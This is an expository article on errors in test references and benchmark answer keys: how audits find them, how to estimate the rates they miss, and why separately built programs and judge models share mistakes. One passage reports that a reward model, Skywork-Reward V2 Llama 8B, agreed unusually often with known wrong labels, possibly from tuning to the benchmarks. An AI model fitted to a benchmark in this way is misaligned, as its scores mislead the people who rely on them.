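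A tester can apply a mathematical relation exactly, because −x has only one meaning, but a relation between sentences may be valid for one task and wrong for another. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. Cho and colleagues use a similar pair of sentences to point out that if the system gives a numerical score instead, the stronger word may correctly raise it.

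A false relation can do the same damage as a fault-enforcing test. Some tools run a program many times and look for possible relations in its outputs. If such a tool ran the leap-year function without the century rule, it would find that the function always gives the same answer for a year and the year four later. The faulty function would always satisfy this relation, while a correct one would break it at 1896 and 1900. Researchers who build these tools call the relations they find "likely" until an expert has confirmed them, and Chen, Kuo and colleagues warn that a faulty program can produce erroneous ones.

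Language models can now write relations too. In an experiment described in *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 generated relations for the parking software of a self-driving car. Their quality varied with the complexity of the system, the detail in the request and the number of relations requested, so people had to check them. Newer models may do better, but some of the methods that Zheng and colleagues survey have the model derive relations from source code, so a fault in the code could end up in the relation. Deriving relations from requirements avoids that problem. It also helps if the model that writes the relations is not the reference, because a model used for both could bring the same misunderstanding to the relations and the reference answers.

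Even the consistency floor depends on pairs whose claims can't both be true. A model generating the pairs might match "61 is larger than 50" with "61 is smaller than 72", which are both true. Two models that correctly accepted both claims would then be counted as sharing an error, and the floor would no longer be a guaranteed minimum.

In a few fields, mathematicians can prove that a relation is valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) deals with one of them, programs that look for the best plan under given limits. For example, if a factory gets more raw material and nothing else changes, its maximum profit can't fall. Testers can derive any number of such relations from theory instead of guessing them. If the tester has described the problem correctly, for instance by stating which figures are limits and which are costs, a violation proves that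 the program misrepresents the problem.

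## The case for auditing the answer key

Checking relations between answers exposes some wrong entries in a reference, but it doesn't show how many remain. Some evaluators think benchmark users need this number above all. They treat an answer key as data, and all data contain errors at some rate, which is e in the score formula. A score of 95% means something different if e is 0.1% than if it is 10%, so they think benchmark maintainers should check entries against the questions and their sources, estimate e, and publish it beside the scores.

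The obstacle is the time an audit takes. ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, has 50,000 images in the set that researchers use for testing. Experts who reviewed some of them took 67 seconds per image, so one expert would need about 930 hours for the whole set. Most auditors therefore let software choose which entries people check, and the selection method limits what the audit can find.

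### Confident learning

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious labels.

1. A classifier estimates the probability of every possible label for each item. It must not have learned from that item, or it may just have memorised the label.
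2. For each label, the software averages the classifier's probability for that label over the items that carry it. This average becomes the label's threshold. If images labelled "tiger" get an average probability of 0.8 for "tiger", the threshold is 0.8.
3. Any item whose probability for "tiger" reaches 0.8 counts as a probable tiger, whatever its current label. An item that reaches several thresholds counts only towards its most probable label.
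4. The software tabulates current labels against probable ones and rescales the counts to match the number of items with each current label. The share of items whose two labels differ is the estimated error rate.
5. The software ranks all items by how far the probability of the current label falls below that of the best alternative. If the estimated error rate is 5%, it flags the top 5%.

Each label has its own threshold because a classifier may be more confident about some labels than others. The method assumes that the chance of a mix-up depends only on the true label. This is roughly right, since annotators confuse tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players, but a blurred photo of a tiger is surely easier to mislabel than a sharp one.

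Five workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then saw each flagged item with its current label and the software's suggestion, and chose one, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the current label. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged items.

| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
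|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
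| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged items. On average, about half the flags were right, so the human check was essential. On ImageNet, replacing every flagged label with the software's suggestion would have corrected 1,428 labels and made 2,524 correct ones wrong.

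Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models. Removing the errors hardly changed the overall ranking. But on the 1,428 images where the workers had agreed on a better label, some of the best models became the worst. The two middle columns below correspond to m and c in the score formula.

| Model | Repeats the wrong label (m) | Gives the corrected label (c) | Rank with wrong labels | Rank with corrected labels |
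|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

These images make up about 2.9% of the test set after the ambiguous ones are removed. By the formula, the wrong labels lower ResNet-18's score by about 0.8 points more than they lower the score of the much larger NASNet-Large, which is not enough to close the gap between them. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of such images rose to about 9%.

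Northcutt and colleagues suspect that large models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. The table supports this only weakly. A ResNet-50 model selected the images and suggested the corrected labels, which may have favoured models that resemble it. Also, two versions of the same design, from the software libraries PyTorch and Keras, came 2nd and 28th, so size can't be the whole explanation.

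### Questions that stronger models get wrong more often

Confident learning requires a classifier for the benchmark's own labels, which is awkward when every question has different options. The method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) requires only a record of which models matched the key on which questions. Land and Bikel collected 114 language models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involve choosing the best of several chatbot responses, and three contain multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science.

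Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams. It draws a curve for each question that links a test-taker's ability, θ, to the chance P of giving the answer in the key. The version with four parameters is:

P = L + (U − L) × σ(k(θ − b))

The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b sets where the curve rises and k sets how steeply. L is the floor, the rate at which very weak models match the key, which would be about 25% if they guessed among four options. U is the ceiling, the rate at which an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. A sound question has a ceiling near 1. If the key is wrong, strong models choose other answers and the ceiling drops.

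Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability, using only questions on which better models tended to do better. They then fitted each question's curve twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fit the responses better. Two made-up curves with k = 2 and b = 0 show the difference.

| Model's ability | Sound question (L = 0.25, U = 1) | Suspicious question (L = 0.8, U = 0) |
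|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 34% match the key | 70% match the key |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 40% |
| 1 (strong) | 91% | 10% |

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions with usable responses. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (no single answer was clearly best), compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. A much cruder method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models miss the key's answer, reached 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from the best models disagreeing with the key.

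GPT-5.4 gave those verdicts after reading strong models' arguments for and against each label. Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label on a question that was really subjective. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out a mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models. Such a mistake would make a correct label rank as suspicious, and GPT-5.4 would then judge it wrong.

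A difficult question with a tempting wrong option can produce the same falling curve, because weak models guess and stronger ones converge on it. The method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-validated, graduate-level science questions, and Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms of this kind. They therefore regard a flag as a reason for someone to check the question, never as a correction. The method also can't use questions on which all the models give the same answer. In 27 cases, every generative model in the panel rejected the key's answer. Land and Bikel read these themselves and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective.

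### Errors that later benchmarks inherit

Builders often make a new benchmark from an old one and keep its answer key. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, includes one about how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key has 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. When other researchers turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, they kept 150 as the right answer and left 240 out of the options.

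Land and Bikel traced another error through three benchmarks. SciBench, the original collection, gives the correct answer of 209.1 metres to a calculus problem about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question and marked 198.7 as correct, although 209.1 was also an option. JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge responses, took its labels from MMLU-Pro. Its label for this problem favours a response of 198.7 over one of 202.7, so a model is scored as correct for preferring one wrong answer to another. Correcting MMLU-Pro wouldn't correct JudgeBench unless somebody also rebuilt JudgeBench.

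Agreement with known errors can also be a sign that a model was fitted to a benchmark. On the benchmarks of chatbot responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores responses, agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had flagged, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they couldn't tell which without access to the training data.

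### MedCalc-Bench

In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient's case notes and calculates a medical score, such as the patient's risk of bleeding. The benchmark covers 55 such scores and has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions. GPT-3.5 matched case notes with suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the facts each score needs, and Python scripts combined those facts into the stored answer.

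*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the test questions in three phases and left the expensive work for last.

In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the case notes, the stored answer and the record of how the builders had derived it. It could search the web for the official scoring rules. Five runs examined each question, and the auditors flagged the answer if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful mistake. This happened for 279 questions, or 26.6%. The flagged answers that they inspected had three kinds of fault:

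- GPT-4 had extracted the wrong fact. In one case it seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that no living patient could have.
- The script was wrong. The one for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one of its components twice.
- The question had no answer. One asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's was low.

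In the second phase, Gemini received only the notes and the question and worked out the answer from scratch, again in five runs. It could also reply that the notes didn't support an answer. The runs agreed closely enough on 887 questions. On 220 of these, the new answer differed from the stored one by more than 5%, and on another 66 the runs agreed that no answer was possible. These 286 questions are 27.3% of the test. The same model did the work in both phases and could misread the same rule each time, so the similar totals are weaker evidence than they appear.

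In the third phase, three physicians reworked 50 of the 286 disputed questions without seeing either answer, one physician to each question. They agreed with Gemini's answer on 37 questions and with the stored answer on 10. So the stored answers to disputed questions were mostly wrong, but Gemini was also wrong about a quarter of the time. The sample came from a list that put the largest disagreements first, so the stored answers may be right more often on the remaining disputed questions.

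No physician looked at the other 761 questions. Gemini's answer matched the stored one on 601 of them, and its runs did not agree on an answer for the remaining 160. Ye and colleagues still treat all 761 as agreeing to within 5% when they estimate the error for the whole test.

The physicians' comments explain why some disputes have no clear answer. Many case notes follow a patient over several weeks, and the question doesn't specify which day's score to calculate. Official rules also change. Older US guidance for comparing opioid doses multiplied a high dose of methadone by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7.

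Ye and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers affect training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding each response that matched the expected answer. One copy learned from the original answers to 4,593 training questions and the other from Gemini's new answers. Everything else was the same, and both copies started at 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%.

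The direction of that difference is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The published interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow for a test of only 50 questions and seems to reflect the variation between stages of training, not the choice of questions. Those 50 were also the ones where the two sets of answers differed most. Across all 887 questions the gap was 8.7 points, but the expected answers there came mainly from Gemini, as did the better copy's training answers. On three related medical tests the gap was about one point.

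### What happens when auditors review only disagreements

Each of these audits started with cases where a model disagreed with the key. That is a sensible use of limited time if the aim is to correct as many entries as possible, but it's a poor way to judge that model.

Suppose a key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and a model repeats 30 of those errors and answers every other question correctly. The model disagrees with the key on 20 questions, so an auditor who reviews only the disagreements finds 20 errors and misses 30. After the corrections, the model matches the key on every question.

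| Tested system | Score with original key | Score after the audit | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model whose disagreements the auditor reviewed | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| A flawless model | 95% | 97% | 100% |

The audit has cut the share of wrong answers in the key from 5% to 3%, but the first model's score is now further from its true value. The auditor looks only at questions for which the model got no credit, so these corrections can't lower its score. The model shares every remaining error, so m has risen from 0.6 to 1.

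Using several models helps because an error escapes only if all of them repeat it, but models tend to repeat the same errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes an audit of MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, using answers from three models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. Shuffling the answers between questions, which removes any real connection, reduced this to 26% or 27%. On 134 questions, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the key. Because models agree on wrong answers so often, the audit treats these questions only as candidates for review.

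### Sampling the answers that nobody disputes

An auditor can estimate how many errors a search for disagreements has missed by checking a random sample of the agreed answers. In the example above, the model and the key agree on 980 questions, 30 of them wrongly. A random sample of 100 would contain about three errors, with a 96% chance of at least one. Finding three would suggest about 29 errors among the 980, close to the true 30.

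Northcutt and colleagues had experts check the labels on 1,934 ImageNet images: one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 categories and one flagged image from each of the 934 categories that had any. Labels were wrong on 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, the 16% amounts to about 7,100 errors, compared with the 2,916 that the workers had confirmed. This check changed the result more than any other step, raising the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

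Most of the additional errors were mild. In more than half of them, the image showed both the labelled object and another one. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a label that was completely wrong and could be replaced with an obvious correct one. An error rate therefore means little unless the auditor also publishes what counts as an error.

Other audits have also found many errors outside the flagged group. By Land and Bikel's figures, the 3% of unflagged questions with problems come to about 550, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a set of paired chatbot responses in which people marked the better one. The auditors flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed errors in 191. But the error rate among flagged pairs, 31.5%, was only about 1.7 times the rate among random pairs, which implies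 a random rate of 18% or 19%. If that rate is right, the unflagged pairs contain about 1,500 errors.

An audit's findings can depend on which group the auditor samples. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) covers job advertisements that an AI model had labelled as remote or not. Reviewers audited 350 of them and found 62 remote jobs the model had missed and eight non-remote jobs it had labelled remote. The missed jobs accounted for about 91% of the bias in the study's statistical estimate, though the margin of error was wide. An audit of only the jobs labelled remote would not have found any of these missed jobs.

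A random sample has to be large to exclude a low error rate. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) had a language model make two separate passes over the materials of 1,507 tasks in which AI agents reproduce known security flaws. Experts settled the 107 tasks on which the passes disagreed, and reviewers who didn't know the model's verdicts rechecked 90 of the other 1,400. Two of those 90 verdicts were wrong, which gives an error rate of 0.85% after weighting for how the sample was drawn. But two errors in a simple random sample of 90 would be compatible with any rate from about 0.3% to 8%.

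### Getting more from each review

Weighting lets an auditor concentrate on suspicious entries without distorting the estimated error rate. Suppose a key has 100 suspicious entries and 900 others. The auditor checks 50 of the suspicious ones and finds 20 errors, then checks 90 of the others and finds three. The raw rate, 23 errors in 140 checks, is 16%. But each suspicious entry checked represents two entries, and each other entry checked represents ten, so the estimated total is 20 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 70 errors, or 7% of the key.

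Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, refined this idea for 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Their software predicts which checks would reduce the uncertainty most, uses those predictions to pick the next record, and weights the result. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The margin of error remains valid however often the auditor looks at it, so the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence typically took 603 checks, compared with 4,021 for an existing method with a similar guarantee.

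The rate alone would not have been enough for these records, because landowners can earn conservation payments that depend on species diversity. The original labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the experts' labels gave 4.94. Mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species, so it changes the score much more than confusing two common antelopes. Similarly, the effect of errors in an answer key depends on which models repeat them, so a published e is more useful with an estimate of m for each model.

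### Seeded errors and two reviewers

Auditors can also plant known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If an auditor changes 20 correct answers to wrong ones and the reviewers catch 15, they presumably catch about three quarters of the real errors too. If they also find 30 real errors, there are about 40 real errors in total.

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A planted error may also turn out not to be a mistake. RM-Bench's builders used a model to insert mistakes into good responses, and Land and Bikel found that in some pairs the altered response was as good as the original. And auditors can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of.

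The other way uses two reviewers who search the same entries separately, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. Suppose that Ann finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Ben found 20 of Ann's 40, so he seems to find about half of all errors. If his 30 are half, the total is about 60:

total = (Ann's errors × Ben's errors) / errors found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

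Together they found 50 different errors, so about ten remain.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that Ben is equally likely to find an error whether or not Ann found it. In practice, some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose the key really has 100 errors, of which 60 are visible to both reviewers and 40 need knowledge that neither has. Ann finds two thirds of the visible errors and Ben finds half, so the counts are again 40 for Ann, 30 for Ben and 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, and the other 40 can't be detected from these figures. If Ann and Ben specialise in different subjects, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

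Two language models make poor reviewers for this purpose because they often share mistakes, as the MMStar audit found. Five runs of the same model, like those in the MedCalc-Bench audit, are worse. They even out random slips, but if the model gets a rule wrong, it may do so in all five runs. People with different training are a better choice. Having an expert check every item in a random sample avoids the need to assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, provided the expert can recognise every error.

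### Mistakes in the audit itself

An audit needs its own software, and that software can be wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded five kinds of fault in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which they ran with two open models. They edited each question and looked at whether the model's answer changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise, but they did not check answer keys.

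| Kind of fault | What happened | How it looked in the results |
|---|---|---|
| The edit has no effect | The code changed how the options were labelled in a place that the scorer didn't read, so every such edit to two benchmarks did nothing | Changes of format didn't affect the models |
| The software misreads responses | A text-matching rule recognised only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | The model seemed less accurate, and sensitive to format |
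| The scoring contradicts the benchmark's purpose | On CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes, the scorer treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer | A heavily biased model scored 99%, as if it were fair |
| The margin of error ignores pairing | The code resampled original and edited questions separately, although each edit belongs to one original | An estimate of about 9.5 had an interval 26.4 wide |
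| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | On BBQ, which tests for social bias, a fair model keeps its answer when a person's group changes, but the measure rewarded change | A fair model looked the same as a broken benchmark |

One fault appeared when Li and colleagues repaired the scoring of ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, by switching it to the probabilities that a model gives for its next word. The software returned only the 50 most likely words, and for most questions neither of the two possible verdicts was among them. The scorer then defaulted to the more common verdict, so changes of format seemed to have no effect on the model. Li and colleagues noticed the fault only when they looked at the raw probabilities.

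Li and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete or that it applies to other kinds of audit, but an audit of an answer key could go wrong in the same way. If an auditor saved the corrections to a file that the scorer never read, every model's score would stay the same, and the auditor might conclude that the errors had been harmless. Submitting the corrected answers as a model's responses would expose the mistake, because a scorer still using the old key would mark the changed answers wrong.

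Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a log of every fault they find in their own work. Each entry should explain how they found the fault, which results it affected and by how much, whether it was there from the start or was introduced by a repair, and which test now checks for it.

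## Do separately made references make separate mistakes?

The estimate from Ann's and Ben's lists is right only if they miss errors independently. Differential testing, majority votes and panels of judges rest on much the same assumption, that people or models who work separately make separate mistakes. How much a second reference helps a test suite depends on what share of the first one's mistakes it repeats. If it repeats 2%, comparing the two exposes nearly all of the mistakes, but if it repeats 60%, most of them stay in the suite as answers that two sources agree on.

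### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In 1984 Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs make separate mistakes. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it together. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. To decide, it checks 15 conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and it produces 241 yes-or-no results.

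Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each one, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Their reference was a 28th program, the "gold program", which had already run on several million test cases in an earlier experiment. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

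The programs were good. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst version failed on just under 1% of the inputs. To find out whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the failure rates of the 27 versions, then:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

A similar formula gives the chance that exactly one version fails, and the remainder is the chance that at least two do. Over a million tests, this comes to about 126 expected coincident failures. There were 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations more than expected.

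| Versions that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The tests on which three or more versions failed are even harder to explain by chance. If the versions failed independently at these rates, we would expect less than one such test in the million, but there were 704.

The gold program was a single reference and could have been wrong. But a mistake that only the gold program made would have caused all 27 versions to appear to fail on the same test, and no more than eight ever did.

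Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of them in two or more programs. In one shared fault, programs had to recognise three points on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on unclear wording in the specification. Working in different places also did little to prevent shared failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too.

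### What the critics objected to

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, rejected the result, as did three former students. Knight and Leveson answered them about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply is one side's account, but it quotes the critics at length.

The UCLA critics pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that a voting system compares outputs, so the number of identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail together. Many of the faults in their own programs looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether its programs failed independently.

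Critics also objected that students in a class, with no common development standards, had produced casual work. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. A NASA project then removed most of the doubt, because its results also ruled out independence even though its programmers, at four universities, wrote their 20 versions with methods close to the ones the critics recommended. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the project team.

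The critics also thought the task was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was 6 pages long and their own UCLA specification was 64. According to Knight and Leveson, the 6-page specification was short because it let the programmers choose their methods, whereas the UCLA one prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results.

Mark Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make *similar* errors, while Knight and Leveson had counted any simultaneous failure. They replied that a system with no majority has failed too, because it can't do its job. Joseph's objection matters more for test suites than for aircraft, because two references that are wrong in different ways still disagree, which shows a tester that at least one is wrong. But the distinction made little difference in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Each of the 241 results is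 a yes or a no, so two versions that get the same one wrong must give the same wrong answer, and a vote on each result separately failed just as often.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, and they did not know whether the result would extend to others. People on either side sometimes assumed they had claimed more.

### Why working separately is not enough

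Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that needs no contact between the programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer writes a version that fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

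P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that half of all programmers fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and that nobody fails on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.5%, so independence predicts that two versions will both fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs. But on average they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of the total and 100 times the prediction. The second version fails on half of the inputs that the first fails on, so comparing the two exposes only half of the first one's mistakes, even though the programmers worked separately.

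Stricter isolation can't remove this kind of dependence, but a change of method can. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop in deliberately different ways. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

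The covariance is large if both methods struggle with the same inputs, and negative if each does well where the other does badly. If method A has trouble with only 1% of the inputs and method B with only a different 1%, the two versions never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. This is a reason to expect that comparing different kinds of reference, as JEST does with a specification's text and working engines, will reveal more mistakes than adding another program of the same kind.

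### Programs written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

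One bad version with 10,469 failures makes that look milder than the tenfold excess in 1984. It failed so often that some of its failures would overlap with other versions' by chance, and it accounts for most of the 115. The 13 Pascal versions alone had 419 coincident failures, where fewer than three would be expected if they failed independently.

The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, which is possible only if 16 of the 21 had identical failures. Versions from different agent systems matched almost as often as versions from the same one, and some versions written in different programming languages also matched. If a suite builder had picked one of the 16 as a reference and checked it against another of the 48 versions chosen at random, the check would have had about a one in three chance of finding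 none of the reference's mistakes.

Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. The specification was clear about this, but less clear about how to compare angles. Some versions "failed" there because they used a different reasonable calculation from the one in the reference program. The counts include these failures, so they slightly overstate how often the agents were wrong.

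Campos and three colleagues tested a wider range of tasks by having twelve models write programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They dropped every program that failed a few basic tests. Two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would share about F₁F₂/T failures by chance, or about one if each fails 3 of 10. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

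A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs raised that slightly, to 91%. Campos and colleagues also compared this gain with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

| Five programs that differ in | Share of the possible gain, all the same | Share of the possible gain, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
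| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helps more than rewording the prompt, but the choice of models matters too. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting than without it. The most reliable pair was right 97% of the time, just behind the best single model, at 98%. The twelve models were mostly small or fairly old, so newer ones may behave differently, though much more recent models have made the geometry mistake.

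The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them came from the same misconception, that overall quantities such as the size of a grid were enough to solve a problem about its layout. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for varied reasoning but less serious for a tester, because programs that express one misconception in different ways still give different answers.

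### How many votes nine judges are worth

A panel of judge models is also a set of references. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

To measure how much the nine judges add, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges each have the same error variance, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much:

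effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges like these can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by more than six points. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, an error rate of 9%. The rate would have been about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, which fits Gorbett and colleagues' finding that mixing families does little to reduce false agreement.

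Differences in how hard people find the items explain only a small part of this. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people had disagreed on them and simulated judges who erred independently within each group. The simulated panel scored about 94%. The grouping accounted for only 7% of the gap between independent judges and the real ones, or 13.5% with finer groups. Evidently, some items are hard for the models but not especially hard for people.

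By the same formula, ten people were worth between four and six votes. That somewhat overstates how independent people's errors are. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's hundred, so the figure includes only the dependence that comes from some items being harder than others. And if most people made the same mistake on an item, the answer key would count that mistake as correct.

### Better models and wrong keys

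The best models share more of their remaining errors, so they may not be the safest choice for a second opinion. Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers across hundreds of models and found that two models agree on wrong answers more often if they come from the same company or have the same architecture. Even after allowing for this, they found that pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones.

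In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern in judges that pick the better of two chatbot responses. Their main panel combined five small open models with two prompt styles. The ten resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

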